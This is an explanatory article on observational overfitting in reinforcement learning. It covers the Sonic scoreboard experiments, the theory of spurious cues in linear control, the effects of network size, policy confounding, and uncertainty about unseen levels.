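# Observational overfitting and spurious visual cues in reinforcement learning agents

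## What is observational overfitting?

Observational overfitting occurs when a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, comes to rely on something in its input that has no bearing on how the task works, such as a clock in the corner of a game screen. The agent then does worse when the clock no longer correlates with the right action. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term, with the Sega platform game *Sonic the Hedgehog* as its motivating example.

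### The Sonic scoreboard

In a Sonic game, the character runs and jumps through a level, mostly from left to right, while the camera follows. In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), Nichol, Pfau and colleagues at OpenAI turned three of these games into a benchmark with 58 levels, 47 for training and 11 for testing. The reward is proportional to how far right the character has got. Song and colleagues trained agents on the 47 levels until the agents reached a reward of 5,000. They then made saliency maps, which are heatmaps that estimate how strongly each part of an image affects an agent's output. The hot spots included the timer at the top left and background objects such as clouds and textures.

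Two further experiments provide stronger evidence than a heatmap. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a reward of 5,000 in training. Song and colleagues also covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and measured reward on the 11 unseen levels. Reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one called IMPALA, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. These gains of 8% and 11% are two to three standard deviations, so the effect is probably real, but it is modest. With or without the scoreboard, agents that earned 5,000 in training earned little more than 1,000 on new levels, so the scoreboard accounts for only a small part of their poor performance there. (The test scores average over several starting positions, so they may not be exactly comparable with the training scores.)

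In the 2019 text, the agent in the scoreboard-only experiment sees the scoreboard, but Song and colleagues (2020), in the version published at the ICLR conference, write that it saw only the timer. With the timer alone, all 47 levels look identical at any given second, so the agent would have to use the same schedule of button presses for all of them. The full scoreboard also shows the score and the ring count, which can differ between levels. Either way, the agent saw no ground, enemies or pits.

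How can a clock be enough to play by? Every episode of a level begins at the same spot, and the game responds to the same button presses in nearly the same way each time. An agent that has half learned a level therefore arrives at a given pit at about the same second on every attempt. "Jump at fourteen seconds" then earns as much as "jump at the edge of the pit", and the digits always sit in the same place on the screen, which probably makes them the easier thing to pick up. Nichol and colleagues had tried to spoil this sort of trick by adding noise, so that each action has a one-in-four chance of taking effect a frame late. The noise did not spoil it. They wrote a script that ignores the screen altogether and replays, more and more often, the button sequences that have paid best so far. It averaged 1,904 on the test levels, where it had a million timesteps to practice on each. PPO, a standard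 reinforcement learning algorithm, averaged 1,489 when it learned each of those levels from scratch. (Four human players averaged 7,438, so nobody should mistake the script for good play.)

The background's motion also correlates with reward, because the camera follows the character and clouds and hills slide backward as Sonic moves forward. In a fixed level they can serve as landmarks, since the same clouds appear at the same place on every run. Both cues mislead the agent on a new level. Nichol and colleagues chose test levels that mostly reuse the objects and textures of the training levels in different layouts, so the agent sees familiar scenery without the pit that followed it in training.

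A score display can also mislead other kinds of learned network. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from the screen, without playing. The ball mattered most to the prediction in Breakout, and the score display mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, so a change in the score pixels reveals the current reward only in Seaquest. When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest predictions became much noisier and the Breakout predictions did not change. Yet a policy that learned from the noisy Seaquest predictions still did somewhat comparably on the game's true reward, so showing that a network uses a cue does not establish how much it loses without one.

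### States, observations and policies

The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Sonic, the state is the contents of the console's memory, such as the positions and speeds of the character and the enemies. The actions are button combinations, and Nichol and colleagues' learning agents chose from seven. The rewards for moving right add up to 9,000 by the end of a level, and finishing quickly earns a bonus of up to 1,000.

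The agent receives only an observation, which an observation function produces from the state. Here the observation is a color image 320 pixels wide and 224 high. Because the agent does not receive the state itself, the task is strictly a partially observable MDP, although most writers say "MDP" for both. The timer, the clouds and the color of the grass can all change on the screen while the rules of the game stay the same.

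A policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions, usually by giving each action a probability. An episode is one attempt at the task. In the Sonic benchmark, it ends when the character finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes of play. The return is the total reward from some point onward. Most algorithms count later rewards for less, multiplying a reward *k* steps away by γ to the power *k*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also learn a value function, or critic, which estimates the return from a given situation, and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. When the policy and the critic share one network, as they often do, training either one can make the network rely on an irrelevant feature.

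For agents that act from images, a common preprocessing step, also used by Michaud and colleagues, shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 grayscale pixels. It then stacks the latest four frames, because a single still image cannot show which way anything is moving. The network therefore receives 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a corner, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. These layers form the encoder, which outputs a compact list of numbers. A final layer turns the list into a probability for each action, and often another turns it into the critic's estimate.

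The network receives the scoreboard digits in the top left corner as ordinary pixel values, and nothing in this design identifies that area as a scoreboard. Training strengthens whatever connections correlated with higher return.

### Training levels, test levels and the gap between them

For years researchers rarely had a chance to notice the problem, because they tested agents on the same games they had trained them on. Nichol and colleagues called this training "on the test set" and built the Sonic benchmark partly to stop it, but their protocol still let agents train for a million timesteps on each test level. Song and colleagues used a stricter protocol, usually called zero-shot generalization, in which they fixed the policy after training and then tested it on levels it had never seen.

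Kirk and colleagues describe the general setting as a contextual MDP, a family of tasks in which a variable called the context determines the task and stays constant throughout an episode. In Procgen, a suite of games with program-generated levels, the context is the random seed. The standard Procgen procedure is to train on 200 fixed seeds for 25 million steps, then test on the full distribution of seeds.

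The generalization gap measures the loss. Let J_train(π) be the average reward of a policy π on the training levels, and J(π) its average over the whole distribution of levels. Then

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J(π).

Researchers can't run every possible level, so they estimate the second term from a sample. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), for example, subtracts the average on a set of held-out levels. With only 11 test levels, as in Sonic, that estimate is bound to be rough. Training in Sonic stops at the same reward with and without the black rectangle, so the extra 89 and 120 points on the test levels reduce the gap by the same amounts.

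The gap between training and test performance is hard to interpret on its own. An agent that presses buttons at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly on both. A method can shrink the gap by lowering training performance while leaving test performance unchanged. The gap also changes if the test levels happen to be easier or harder than the training levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging a method first by its test performance on a specific kind of problem, such as visual distractors, and using the gap as a supplement. They think the gap is useful when predictability matters, since someone deploying an agent in a new setting might prefer one with a lower test score if its performance drops less between training and testing. That seems right, and it is a reason for any study that claims to fix observational overfitting to report both numbers.

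### Spurious cues, distractors and other ways to overfit

The timer in Sonic is a spurious cue, an observed feature that correlates with reward or progress in training but does not determine the right action. A distractor is an irrelevant visual element that need not correlate with reward, such as a video of traffic playing behind a simulated robot. Kirk and colleagues describe the Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark that changes object colors and camera angles in control tasks. Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, list shadows, clouds and light among the distracting elements they want an agent to ignore.

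In Sonic, clouds are a spurious cue because they scroll as the character moves and so correlate with progress, but clouds that drift past at random during a driving task are only a distractor. Whether something is a cue depends on how it relates to reward in the training data, which can't be determined from a single frame.

The difference matters because random backgrounds and spurious cues harm an agent in different ways. If random backgrounds change throughout training, relying on them doesn't increase reward on average, so the agent has some reason to learn to ignore them, although this may take a lot of experience. If they first appear at test time, the encoder receives patterns it has never processed, and its output may shift in ways the policy cannot handle. A spurious cue is worse in one respect, because using it increases reward throughout training. Song and colleagues made this distinction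 themselves, noting that earlier benchmarks put changing backgrounds behind the game with little or no correlation to progress, whereas theirs required the correlation.

Later papers do not always distinguish the narrow and broad senses. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the narrow sense, a "misleading signal that is correlated with progress" and that fails on new levels. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses the broad sense, attributing overfitting to redundant, task-irrelevant detail of any kind. In work on robots that act from camera images and written instructions, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) again describes a correlation, in which the camera viewpoint, background or lighting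 happens to accompany successful actions in the training data. A method that handles random video backgrounds well may not stop an agent from relying on a timer, so it matters which problem a paper tested.

An agent can also fail on new levels for reasons unrelated to irrelevant pixels. It may have memorized the layout of a maze, or tuned its movements to the exact physics of one simulator. It may have exploited a predictable game by repeating a fixed sequence of actions, as Nichol and colleagues' script did. These are cases of overfitting to the layout or dynamics of the task, which call for different remedies. Kirk and colleagues use self-driving cars to illustrate the different sources of variation. A new city changes the situations the car starts from, and a new road surface changes how the car responds to the controls. New weather or a new time of day changes only the observations, which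 are what the cameras record.

By this standard, Sonic is a mixed case. The 11 test levels have new layouts but mostly familiar objects and textures, so most of the drop from 5,000 could come from agents that never learned to handle unfamiliar terrain. The timer-only agent is a borderline case because it uses an observation, but mainly as an index into a memorized run. For a cleaner test, Song and colleagues ran most of their experiments outside Sonic. They took a single task, kept its states, rewards and transitions fixed, and generated many "levels" that differed only in the observation function. Any performance gap between training and test levels then has to come from what the agent sees.

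## How can training reward favor features that fail on new levels?

Training reward can separate two policies only if they act differently on the training levels. When a rule based on the clock and a rule based on the pit produce the same button presses, as they can in Sonic, the details of the learning algorithm determine which one the agent learns. Song and colleagues built a mathematical model of this situation that researchers can solve by hand in some cases and attach to any task.

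### Features that stay and features that change

In the model, an agent on level θ receives the observation

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the underlying state. The function f is the same on every level and stands for what is worth looking at, such as the character, the enemies and the ground. The function g_θ changes from level to level and stands for the scenery. The function h combines the two outputs. In Sonic, h would be the program that draws the screen, but in most of the experiments it just puts two lists of numbers end to end. Since only the observation changes with θ, a policy that ignores g earns the same on every level and has no generalization gap.

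Song and colleagues call the outputs of g "noise" dimensions, which is a little misleading because g takes the true state as its input, and on any single level its output can reveal the state as fully as f's does. A policy that relies on g fails on a new level only because g encodes the state differently there.

They also treat each θ as a separate MDP and average over a distribution of MDPs. *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that this is unnecessary because the dynamics never change, so the agent faces one MDP with many possible pictures of each state. The two views seem to differ mostly in how they describe the problem, but the single-MDP view makes the fault look more familiar, like that of an image classifier that has seen too few photographs of each object.

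### A worked example with two numbers

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment from the literature. Let the state be a single number s, such as how far a cart has drifted from the center of a track, and let the correct action be k·s for some fixed k. The agent sees the pair (s, c·s), where c is +1 on the training level. The policy multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

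action = w₁·s + w₂·c·s.

With c = +1 the action is (w₁ + w₂)·s, so any two weights that add up to k are perfect. The pair (k, 0) uses only the true signal and (0, k) uses only the cue, but both get the same training reward.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's input. The two inputs are equal, so the two weights receive equal changes. If both start at zero, they rise together until their sum reaches k, so each ends at k/2. On a new level with c = −1, the action is (k/2)·s − (k/2)·s = 0, however far the cart has drifted.

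If the agent instead sees ten copies of the cue, as when a cloud covers far more pixels than an enemy does, eleven equal inputs share the weight and the true signal gets only k/11. If all ten copies change sign on the new level, the action becomes (k/11 − 10k/11)s = −9ks/11, so the agent steers the wrong way at about 82% of the correct strength. A stronger cue has a similar effect. If the agent sees one cue equal to 3s, gradient descent ends with a weight of k/10 on the signal and 3k/10 on the cue, and the cue supplies nine-tenths of the action.

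Training on levels with both signs of c fixes this. The level with c = +1 requires w₁ + w₂ = k and the level with c = −1 requires w₁ − w₂ = k, so the only solution is (k, 0). If both weights start at zero, the two levels' updates to w₂ cancel and it stays at zero. Adding more levels with c = +1 would not help, because they all impose the same constraint.

### The same fault in linear control

The example leaves out time, but in a control task each action also changes the next state. Song and colleagues therefore studied the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a textbook control problem. The state s is a list of numbers, and after an action a the next state is A·s + B·a, where A and B are fixed matrices. Each step has a cost of sᵀQs + aᵀRa, which penalizes large states and large actions. Researchers can compute the exact gradient of the total cost, so the randomness of ordinary reinforcement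 learning does not affect the result.

The agent observes W_c·s followed by W_θ·s. The matrix W_c stays fixed, while the level number serves as the seed for a random W_θ. Both matrices carry the state into a larger space without losing information. By default the signal part has 100 numbers and the noise part 1,000. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the whole observation. If P is the best rule for turning states into actions, then on a single level every policy of the form

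K = [α·P·W_cᵀ, (1 − α)·P·W_θᵀ]

takes exactly the best actions, whatever the value of α. Only α = 1 works on all levels. The two-number example ended at α = 1/2.

Song and colleagues proved that overfitting must occur in a one-step version of the problem. The next state is s + a and the cost is half its squared length, so the best action is −s. Every gradient update to the policy's weights K is a combination of observations from the training levels. If the state has n numbers and the noise part has p, the observations from one level span only n of the n + p directions. Weights in the other directions never change because they don't affect the training cost. If training starts from random weights, those weights stay random, and they affect the agent's actions on a new level because its observations point partly along those directions.

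Their theorem gives the expected cost on a new level after training on m levels, when the noise matrices of those levels are mutually orthogonal. After simplification it is the sum of two parts:

fitting part = n/(2(m + 1)²) · (1 + nm/p)

leftover part = (ψ²n²/2) · ((m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²n/((m + 1)p)),

where ψ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The fitting part is the fault of the two-number example. The policy with the smallest weights that fits all m levels puts m/(m + 1) of the correct weight on the signal, which is half for one level and ten-elevenths for ten. The leftover part comes from the random start.

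With the values Song and colleagues use in their plots (n = 10, p = 1,000, m = 10, ψ = 1), the fitting part is about 0.045 and the leftover part is 50. A policy that always outputs zero has a loss of 5, so a policy that is perfect on its ten training levels has about ten times that loss on a new level, almost entirely because of its initial weights. But ψ = 1 is very large. Common initialization schemes would use about 0.03 for a layer with a thousand inputs, which reduces the leftover part to about 0.05, roughly the same as the fitting part.

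Neither part grows without limit as p increases. But in experiments on the full LQR problem, where costs add up over an unlimited number of steps, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the noise dimension, over a range of roughly 90 to 1,800 dimensions. Song and colleagues fitted this relationship to measurements and did not derive it. They suspect that the more complicated shape of the full cost leads gradient descent to worse solutions.

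Gradient descent does not pick the smallest weights in every control problem. In *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024) studied LQR agents that observe the state directly but train from only a few starting states. Many controllers then fit the training data equally well. The researchers proved that gradient descent on the policy does not settle on the one with the smallest Euclidean norm, whereas in linear prediction it would. How well the controller handles new starting states depends on whether the system's own motion carries the training runs into new directions. If it does not, the controller does not improve in those directions, while in one specially constructed system the controller handles new starting states perfectly. Because the study concerns unfamiliar starting states rather than irrelevant inputs, it does not contradict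 the two-number example, but it is a reason not to assume that the even split holds in other control tasks.

### Simulated bodies with scrambled inputs

To test whether the fault also occurs in neural networks, Song and colleagues applied the same construction to standard control tasks from the Gym library, such as balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and propelling a jointed swimmer (Swimmer). They multiplied the state by a fixed matrix to get 30 signal numbers and by a level-specific matrix to get 100 noise numbers. They then used PPO to train a policy with two layers of 128 units on ten such levels. Test performance rose substantially during training in CartPole and Swimmer, but not in other tasks. Because the construction was identical across tasks, the underlying physics must also affect how much a given amount of overfitting reduces test performance.

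Network design also affected generalization. Adding layers helped in CartPole with tanh units, and widening layers helped in Swimmer with ReLU units. Tanh consistently generalized better than ReLU, but deep tanh networks sometimes trained poorly, as in the running task HalfCheetah. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let deeper networks train stably and also improved test results.

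In another experiment, Song and colleagues generated 84 × 84 images by passing the state through two randomly initialized networks, one the same for every level and one specific to each level. Each network's output filled half of the image. The images don't show anything recognizable, so a network can't benefit from being inherently suited to game graphics. Three convolutional networks still ranked in the same order as on CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. NatureCNN did worst, IMPALA came next and IMPALA-LARGE did best.

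### Hiding the useful half

If the agent receives only g_θ(s), which encodes the state differently in each level, it has nothing general to learn. A policy can still earn reward in training by learning each training level's encoding separately. Song and colleagues used this setup to test memorization and found that, on Swimmer, the networks that had generalized best memorized least. With LQR as the underlying task, NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-LARGE could not memorize even 2.

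Song and colleagues explain their result by implicit regularization, a tendency of the architecture and the training process to favor some solutions over others without an explicit penalty. On this account, the extra residual blocks make it harder for training to reach solutions that treat each level separately. They acknowledge that earlier experiments with mazes had instead found that larger networks memorize more, as one would expect.

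This result is weak evidence about the effect of network size. NatureCNN has about 600,000 parameters and IMPALA about 622,000, a difference of under 4%, yet NatureCNN memorized at least seven times as many levels. The gap is probably due to depth and residual connections. Failure to fit two levels may also partly reflect difficulty in training. Song and colleagues kept all hyperparameters fixed so that only the architecture would vary, but a learning rate that suits a small network may not suit a large one. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) call the learning rate crucial when comparing networks of different sizes, and they adjust it as they widen theirs.

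### Why would a larger network overfit less?

The LQR experiments give the cleanest evidence that policy size affects generalization, because extra layers there add no expressive power. Song and colleagues replaced the policy matrix K with a product of matrices, K₀K₁…K_j, which is still one matrix but changes the path gradient descent takes. Adding 100 × 100 layers reduced the generalization gap, and so did widening a two-layer policy. The norms of the final product, which measure the overall size of its weights, also shrank.

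Part of the benefit of depth may come from smaller initial weights. Each layer was initialized as an orthogonal matrix scaled by 0.5, so every extra square layer halves the initial size of the layers' product. In the one-step theorem, smaller initial weights leave less residual error on new levels. Song and colleagues don't separate the effects of depth and initial size.

They then tried to predict the gap from the trained network alone, using formulas from the theory of supervised learning. These formulas typically multiply the norms of all the layers by a second term that grows with the number of weights. The product of the layers' norms is at least as large as the norm of the layers' product, and it can be far larger. Ten layers of norm 1.2 give 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2, even if the matrix they form together has a norm below 1. So the predicted gap rose as layers were added, while the measured gap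 fell. Most alternative formulas also failed. One product based on the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) tracked the gap as networks got wider, but none tracked it as they got deeper.

Even without these technicalities, small weights don't reliably indicate that a policy will generalize. In the two-number example, the correct policy (k, 0) has a norm of k. The policy that fails on new levels, (k/2, k/2), has a norm of about 0.71k, so choosing the smaller weights selects the wrong policy.

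On CoinRun, Song and colleagues tried a confidence measure, calculated as the gap between the scores of the chosen action and the next best action, divided by a norm of the network. The norms dominated the result, and the measure fell as networks grew. A more basic problem is that a policy can be overconfident in a few situations without losing much total reward. Song and colleagues concluded on their conference poster that "our theoretical understanding of deep RL generalization is poor."

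*Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) is a later theoretical analysis that considers the encoder's output instead of its weights. It covers agents that train in a clean environment and meet distractors only at test time. Under mild assumptions, Lyu, Wan and colleagues bound the generalization gap and conclude that the most important factor is how far the encoder's output moves when the distractor appears. Their experiments on simulated control tasks with altered colors and backgrounds supported this. It also fits the two-number example, where flipping c moves the policy's output from k·s to zero. But measuring that distance requires knowing what the distractors look like, so it cannot replace a prediction made from training data alone.

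### What the model leaves out

In the model, f and g always occupy fixed places in the observation. Song and colleagues point out that this makes the problem trivial to fix by penalizing the first-layer weights attached to g. In a real game, scenery and enemies move around the screen, so no fixed set of weights corresponds to the scenery. They leave a version of h that changes over time, and policies with memory, to future work. They also say it is unclear whether larger networks help in off-policy methods such as Q-learning, which reuse old experience, or in evolution strategies, which don't use gradients.

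CoinRun is a step toward realism because its features move and its layout differs between levels. In CoinRun, simple fully connected networks scored better when they were deeper and wider. But these networks trained on an unlimited supply of levels, so the improvement may reflect better learning in general rather than less reliance on irrelevant detail.

### Later tests of size

Later researchers have mostly studied size on Procgen, where layouts change along with scenery, so a higher test score there does not necessarily mean that an agent relies less on the scenery.

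*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) comes closest to a direct follow-up to the observational overfitting paper, since Jiang co-wrote both. Jesson and Jiang started from VSOP, a learning algorithm designed to explore well, and gave its network 16 frames instead of one, convolutions over time as well as space, and twice as many channels. The average of the middle half of test-level scores rose from 0.43 to 0.70, where 1 is the best possible. They lacked the resources to separate the effect of more frames from that of more channels.

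PPO, the algorithm in the projected Gym experiments, did not improve when Jesson and Jiang gave it the extra frames and the new convolutions, and it got worse in some games. They hypothesize that PPO collects too little new information for a larger model, and that larger models are more prone to memorizing repetitive data. This seems to conflict with the finding that larger networks memorize less. Both could be true if the variety in the training data determines whether a larger network memorizes more or less, but nobody has tested that here. The change to PPO also altered the network's structure without widening it, so it is not a clean test of size.

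Trumpp and colleagues make the stronger case that design matters more than size. The standard IMPALA encoder flattens its final feature maps into one long list, which feeds a layer with separate weights for every position on the screen. At double width, the encoder has 1,441,680 parameters, about 73% of them in that layer. Trumpp and colleagues instead averaged each feature map to a single number, which cut the total to 409,488. Their largest network with averaging scored 17% higher on unseen Procgen levels than the largest standard one, with 35% fewer parameters. On the easy setting, the two designs performed about equally well on training levels and differed mainly on new ones.

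Averaging features across the image discards most information about where they appeared, so it probably makes a rule tied to one corner of the screen harder to learn. Trumpp and colleagues found the largest gains from averaging in games where the view does not follow the character, which is consistent with this. They did not test it directly by adding a timer or other spurious cue.

In double descent, test error rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its data, then falls again as the model grows further. Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*, found this pattern in a simplified method for learning value functions. Performance dropped suddenly when the number of parameters was about equal to the number of states the agent had visited. If policies behave similarly, a larger network could help or hurt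 depending on which side of that point it starts from. Their analysis does not include irrelevant inputs, so it does not bear directly on spurious cues.

Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, claim to see double descent in agents that learn a policy and a critic together, but their evidence does not fully support the claim. They trained five small networks on Frozen-Lake, a simple grid game, and tracked policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices. The largest network's choices stayed random for longer before settling. They interpret falling entropy as a sign of a more general solution, but they did not measure reward on unseen levels and leave that for future work.

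Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, gives a reason to distrust entropy as a measure of whether a policy has converged. In the Procgen policies Keshari examined, 32% to 66% of the entropy was spread over actions with identical effects. In the digging game Miner, a policy that an entropy check would flag as unconverged scored 5.93 on unseen levels, about five times the score of random button presses. The same network scored 0.60, below random play, when it always took its most probable action instead of sampling. These results come from one independent researcher's short training runs, but they mean that two studies can report different generalization gaps for the same network if they choose actions differently.

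Keshari also measured random play on the usual normalized scale for Procgen, where zero is set by the score of a policy trained with its observations hidden. Random play scores below zero in most games, including −0.34 in CoinRun. A percentage improvement in normalized score, such as the 17% from averaging, therefore depends on how well the policy with hidden observations scored.

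## How does an agent's own behavior create false correlations?

Unlike an image classifier trained on a dataset collected beforehand, a reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, because each action helps determine which screen comes next. When the policy changes, so do the training data, and an agent that has settled on one route through a level sees little outside that route. In such a narrow sample, a feature unrelated to the task can predict reward very well.

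### Games that always unfold alike

The simplest case arises in the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard collection of Atari 2600 games for testing agents. In almost all of these games, the same button presses from the same start always produce the same result. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) tested how well an agent could score by exploiting this, using an algorithm called the Brute. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has seen in a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally trying a random move to find a better one. It never generalizes from one screen to a similar one. After 50 million frames, it averaged 6,909 in Asterix and 1,432 in Space Invaders, about twice the scores of DQN, a deep-network form of Q-learning that estimates the return of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate.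 The Brute did worse than DQN in the other three games, including Freeway, where it scored almost nothing.

A network can use the timer or the scrolling scenery to tell how far it is into the run, as in Sonic, so it does not have to store the sequence. The critic can use the same cues to estimate how much reward is left.

Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, a countermeasure in which the emulator has a 0.25 probability at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The average delay is a third of a frame, but a memorized run with ten button changes has just a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of making them all on time. An agent that watches the screen can correct for a late action. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from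 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Randomizing only the start of the game, for example by making the agent wait a random number of frames, is less effective because everything after the start remains predictable, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

The Sonic benchmark also delayed one action in four, yet a script that replayed button sequences beat PPO there. The Brute probably handles delays worse partly because it treats every new history as an unknown situation, so one late action can send it into a branch of the tree that it has never visited. The Sonic script kept replaying its buttons without using the screen, which works wherever the timing need not be exact. The Brute's collapse may therefore overstate how well sticky actions would stop a network that uses a timer as a rough guide.

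### Habits that form as the policy settles

In a task with random elements, a policy can also create a false correlation by becoming consistent. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and illustrates it with a small maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It must then travel right along an upper or lower path to the goal of the same color. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember its recent observations, but after the first step it sees only its location.

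At first, the agent wanders, so its location is unrelated to the signal's color and it has to remember the signal. Later it learns to go up after green and down after purple. From then on, being on the upper path means that the signal was green, so a rule that uses only location earns as much reward as one that uses memory.

The more consistently the agent chooses its path based on the signal, the less it gains from remembering the signal. Suppose it takes the upper path with probability p after green and 1 − p after purple, and the two signals are equally common. If the agent is on the upper path, the chance that the signal was green is also p. Suppose too that the correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong goal gives −1, ignoring step penalties. An agent on the upper path that has forgotten the signal and heads for the green goal earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while an agent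 that remembers earns 1. Remembering therefore adds 2(1 − p) to the average reward, which is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.1 when p is 0.95, and 0 when p is 1.

The formal definition compares what the agent observes with what would happen under an intervention. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state s that the agent's rule uses, here its location. The policy π confounds Φ if, for some state and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

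or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward in the situations that the policy actually visits. On the right, "do" means placing the agent at that location and allowing every history that could have led there. At the green goal, the left side is +1, while the right side can be +1 or −1.

Suau and colleagues tested the agents off their usual route by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. The return of PPO agents in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they committed to their preferred paths. The researchers also swapped the remembered signal and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the signal strongly affected the choice at the far end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it affected only the choice at the start, so the agent had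 learned the right rule and then lost it. A lack of incentive does not by itself explain the loss, which Suau and colleagues attribute to forgetting, since nearly identical runs fill every batch late in training.

The same theory covers both this agent, which ignores something it needs, and the Sonic agent, which relies on something it doesn't need. In another example, the agent must walk a fixed route around penalty squares and can see both its location and a step counter. The counter is useless to an agent that moves at random, but once the agent follows the route, the counter determines its location exactly, so a policy can choose its actions from the counter alone.

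The remedies that Suau and colleagues tried all widen the range of experience in the training data:

- DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes runs from older policies. With room for 100,000 steps, it kept performing optimally in the icy maze long after it had mastered the original. With room for only 10,000, its performance there declined.
- Making DQN keep taking a random action 10% of the time, instead of reducing this to zero, allowed it to cope with the ice even with the small buffer.
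- Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the maze.

Random actions did not help in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must pick up a key near one end and open a door at the other. The test starts the agent near the door without the key, and occasional random actions probably failed because they almost never put the agent in that situation during training. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) reports figures for a slightly different version of the task. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell nearest the door. An agent that picks the better of its two moves 90% of the time, as it would with 20% random actions, has the key on about 99.9% of its visits there.

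Suau found a partial remedy in how the agent weights its experience. Algorithms such as PPO raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to a score. The score can be Q, the expected return after that action, or the advantage, which is Q minus the average return V from that situation. If V depends only on Φ, then

advantage = (1 − P) · (Q − Q̃),

where P is the probability of this particular state and action given Φ, and Q̃ is the weighted average of Q over all the other combinations that look the same to the agent. Common events get small scores and rare ones get large scores. For the agent that picks the better move 90% of the time, moving right with the key scores 0.006 and moving right without it scores −0.994. The corresponding Q-values are 1 and 0, so training on Q strengthens the habit with every success and learns nothing from the failure.

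Training on Q and training on advantages give the same update on average, and the difference matters only because real batches are small. In three grid worlds, PPO agents trained on advantages did well off their usual routes, while those trained on Q did poorly. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the effect, and with rescaling on, the agents failed the Key2Door test again. That would explain why ordinary PPO did badly in the earlier experiments. Larger batches helped in two of the three worlds. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex tasks. Even a large weight does nothing for a situation that never occurs in the data.

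The evidence for policy confounding comes mainly from these grid worlds, which Suau and colleagues built to expose it. They also cite Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), who found that well-trained agents in simulated body-control tasks often failed when started from positions they did not reach in their usual runs. This fits the theory, although an unfamiliar posture could make an agent fail for other reasons.

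### Uncertainty about the level

The failures described so far occur in situations the agent could have reached in training, but new levels add another problem. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that training on a finite set of levels leaves the agent uncertain about how a new level works, even if the screen in principle contains all the information. They also argue that standard training does not teach the agent to act sensibly under that uncertainty.

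Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on a guessing game with 10,000 pictures of clothes. The agent sees one picture and must name the item. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and tries again, up to 20 times. When the trained agent misidentified a new picture, it repeated the same wrong guess every time.

Suppose the training pictures imply that a new picture has an 80% chance of being a coat and a 20% chance of being a pullover. An agent that always answers "coat" loses 20 points when the picture is a pullover, or 4 points on average. An agent that tries "coat" and then "pullover" loses an average of 0.2. For an agent without memory, the best rule is to pick each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance, here two-thirds and one-third, which loses 0.8. All these rules can score the same on the training pictures, because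 the network has learned their labels and can answer correctly the first time, so the training reward doesn't favor the better rules.

Ghosh and colleagues generalize this with the epistemic POMDP. They consider all the environments consistent with what the agent saw in training, each weighted by its probability. Testing is then like placing the agent in one of these environments at random without telling it which. If the weights are right, a policy's expected test return equals its weighted average return across the environments. A policy that is best in 99% of the possible environments can therefore do worse on average than random play if its return in the remaining 1% is low enough.

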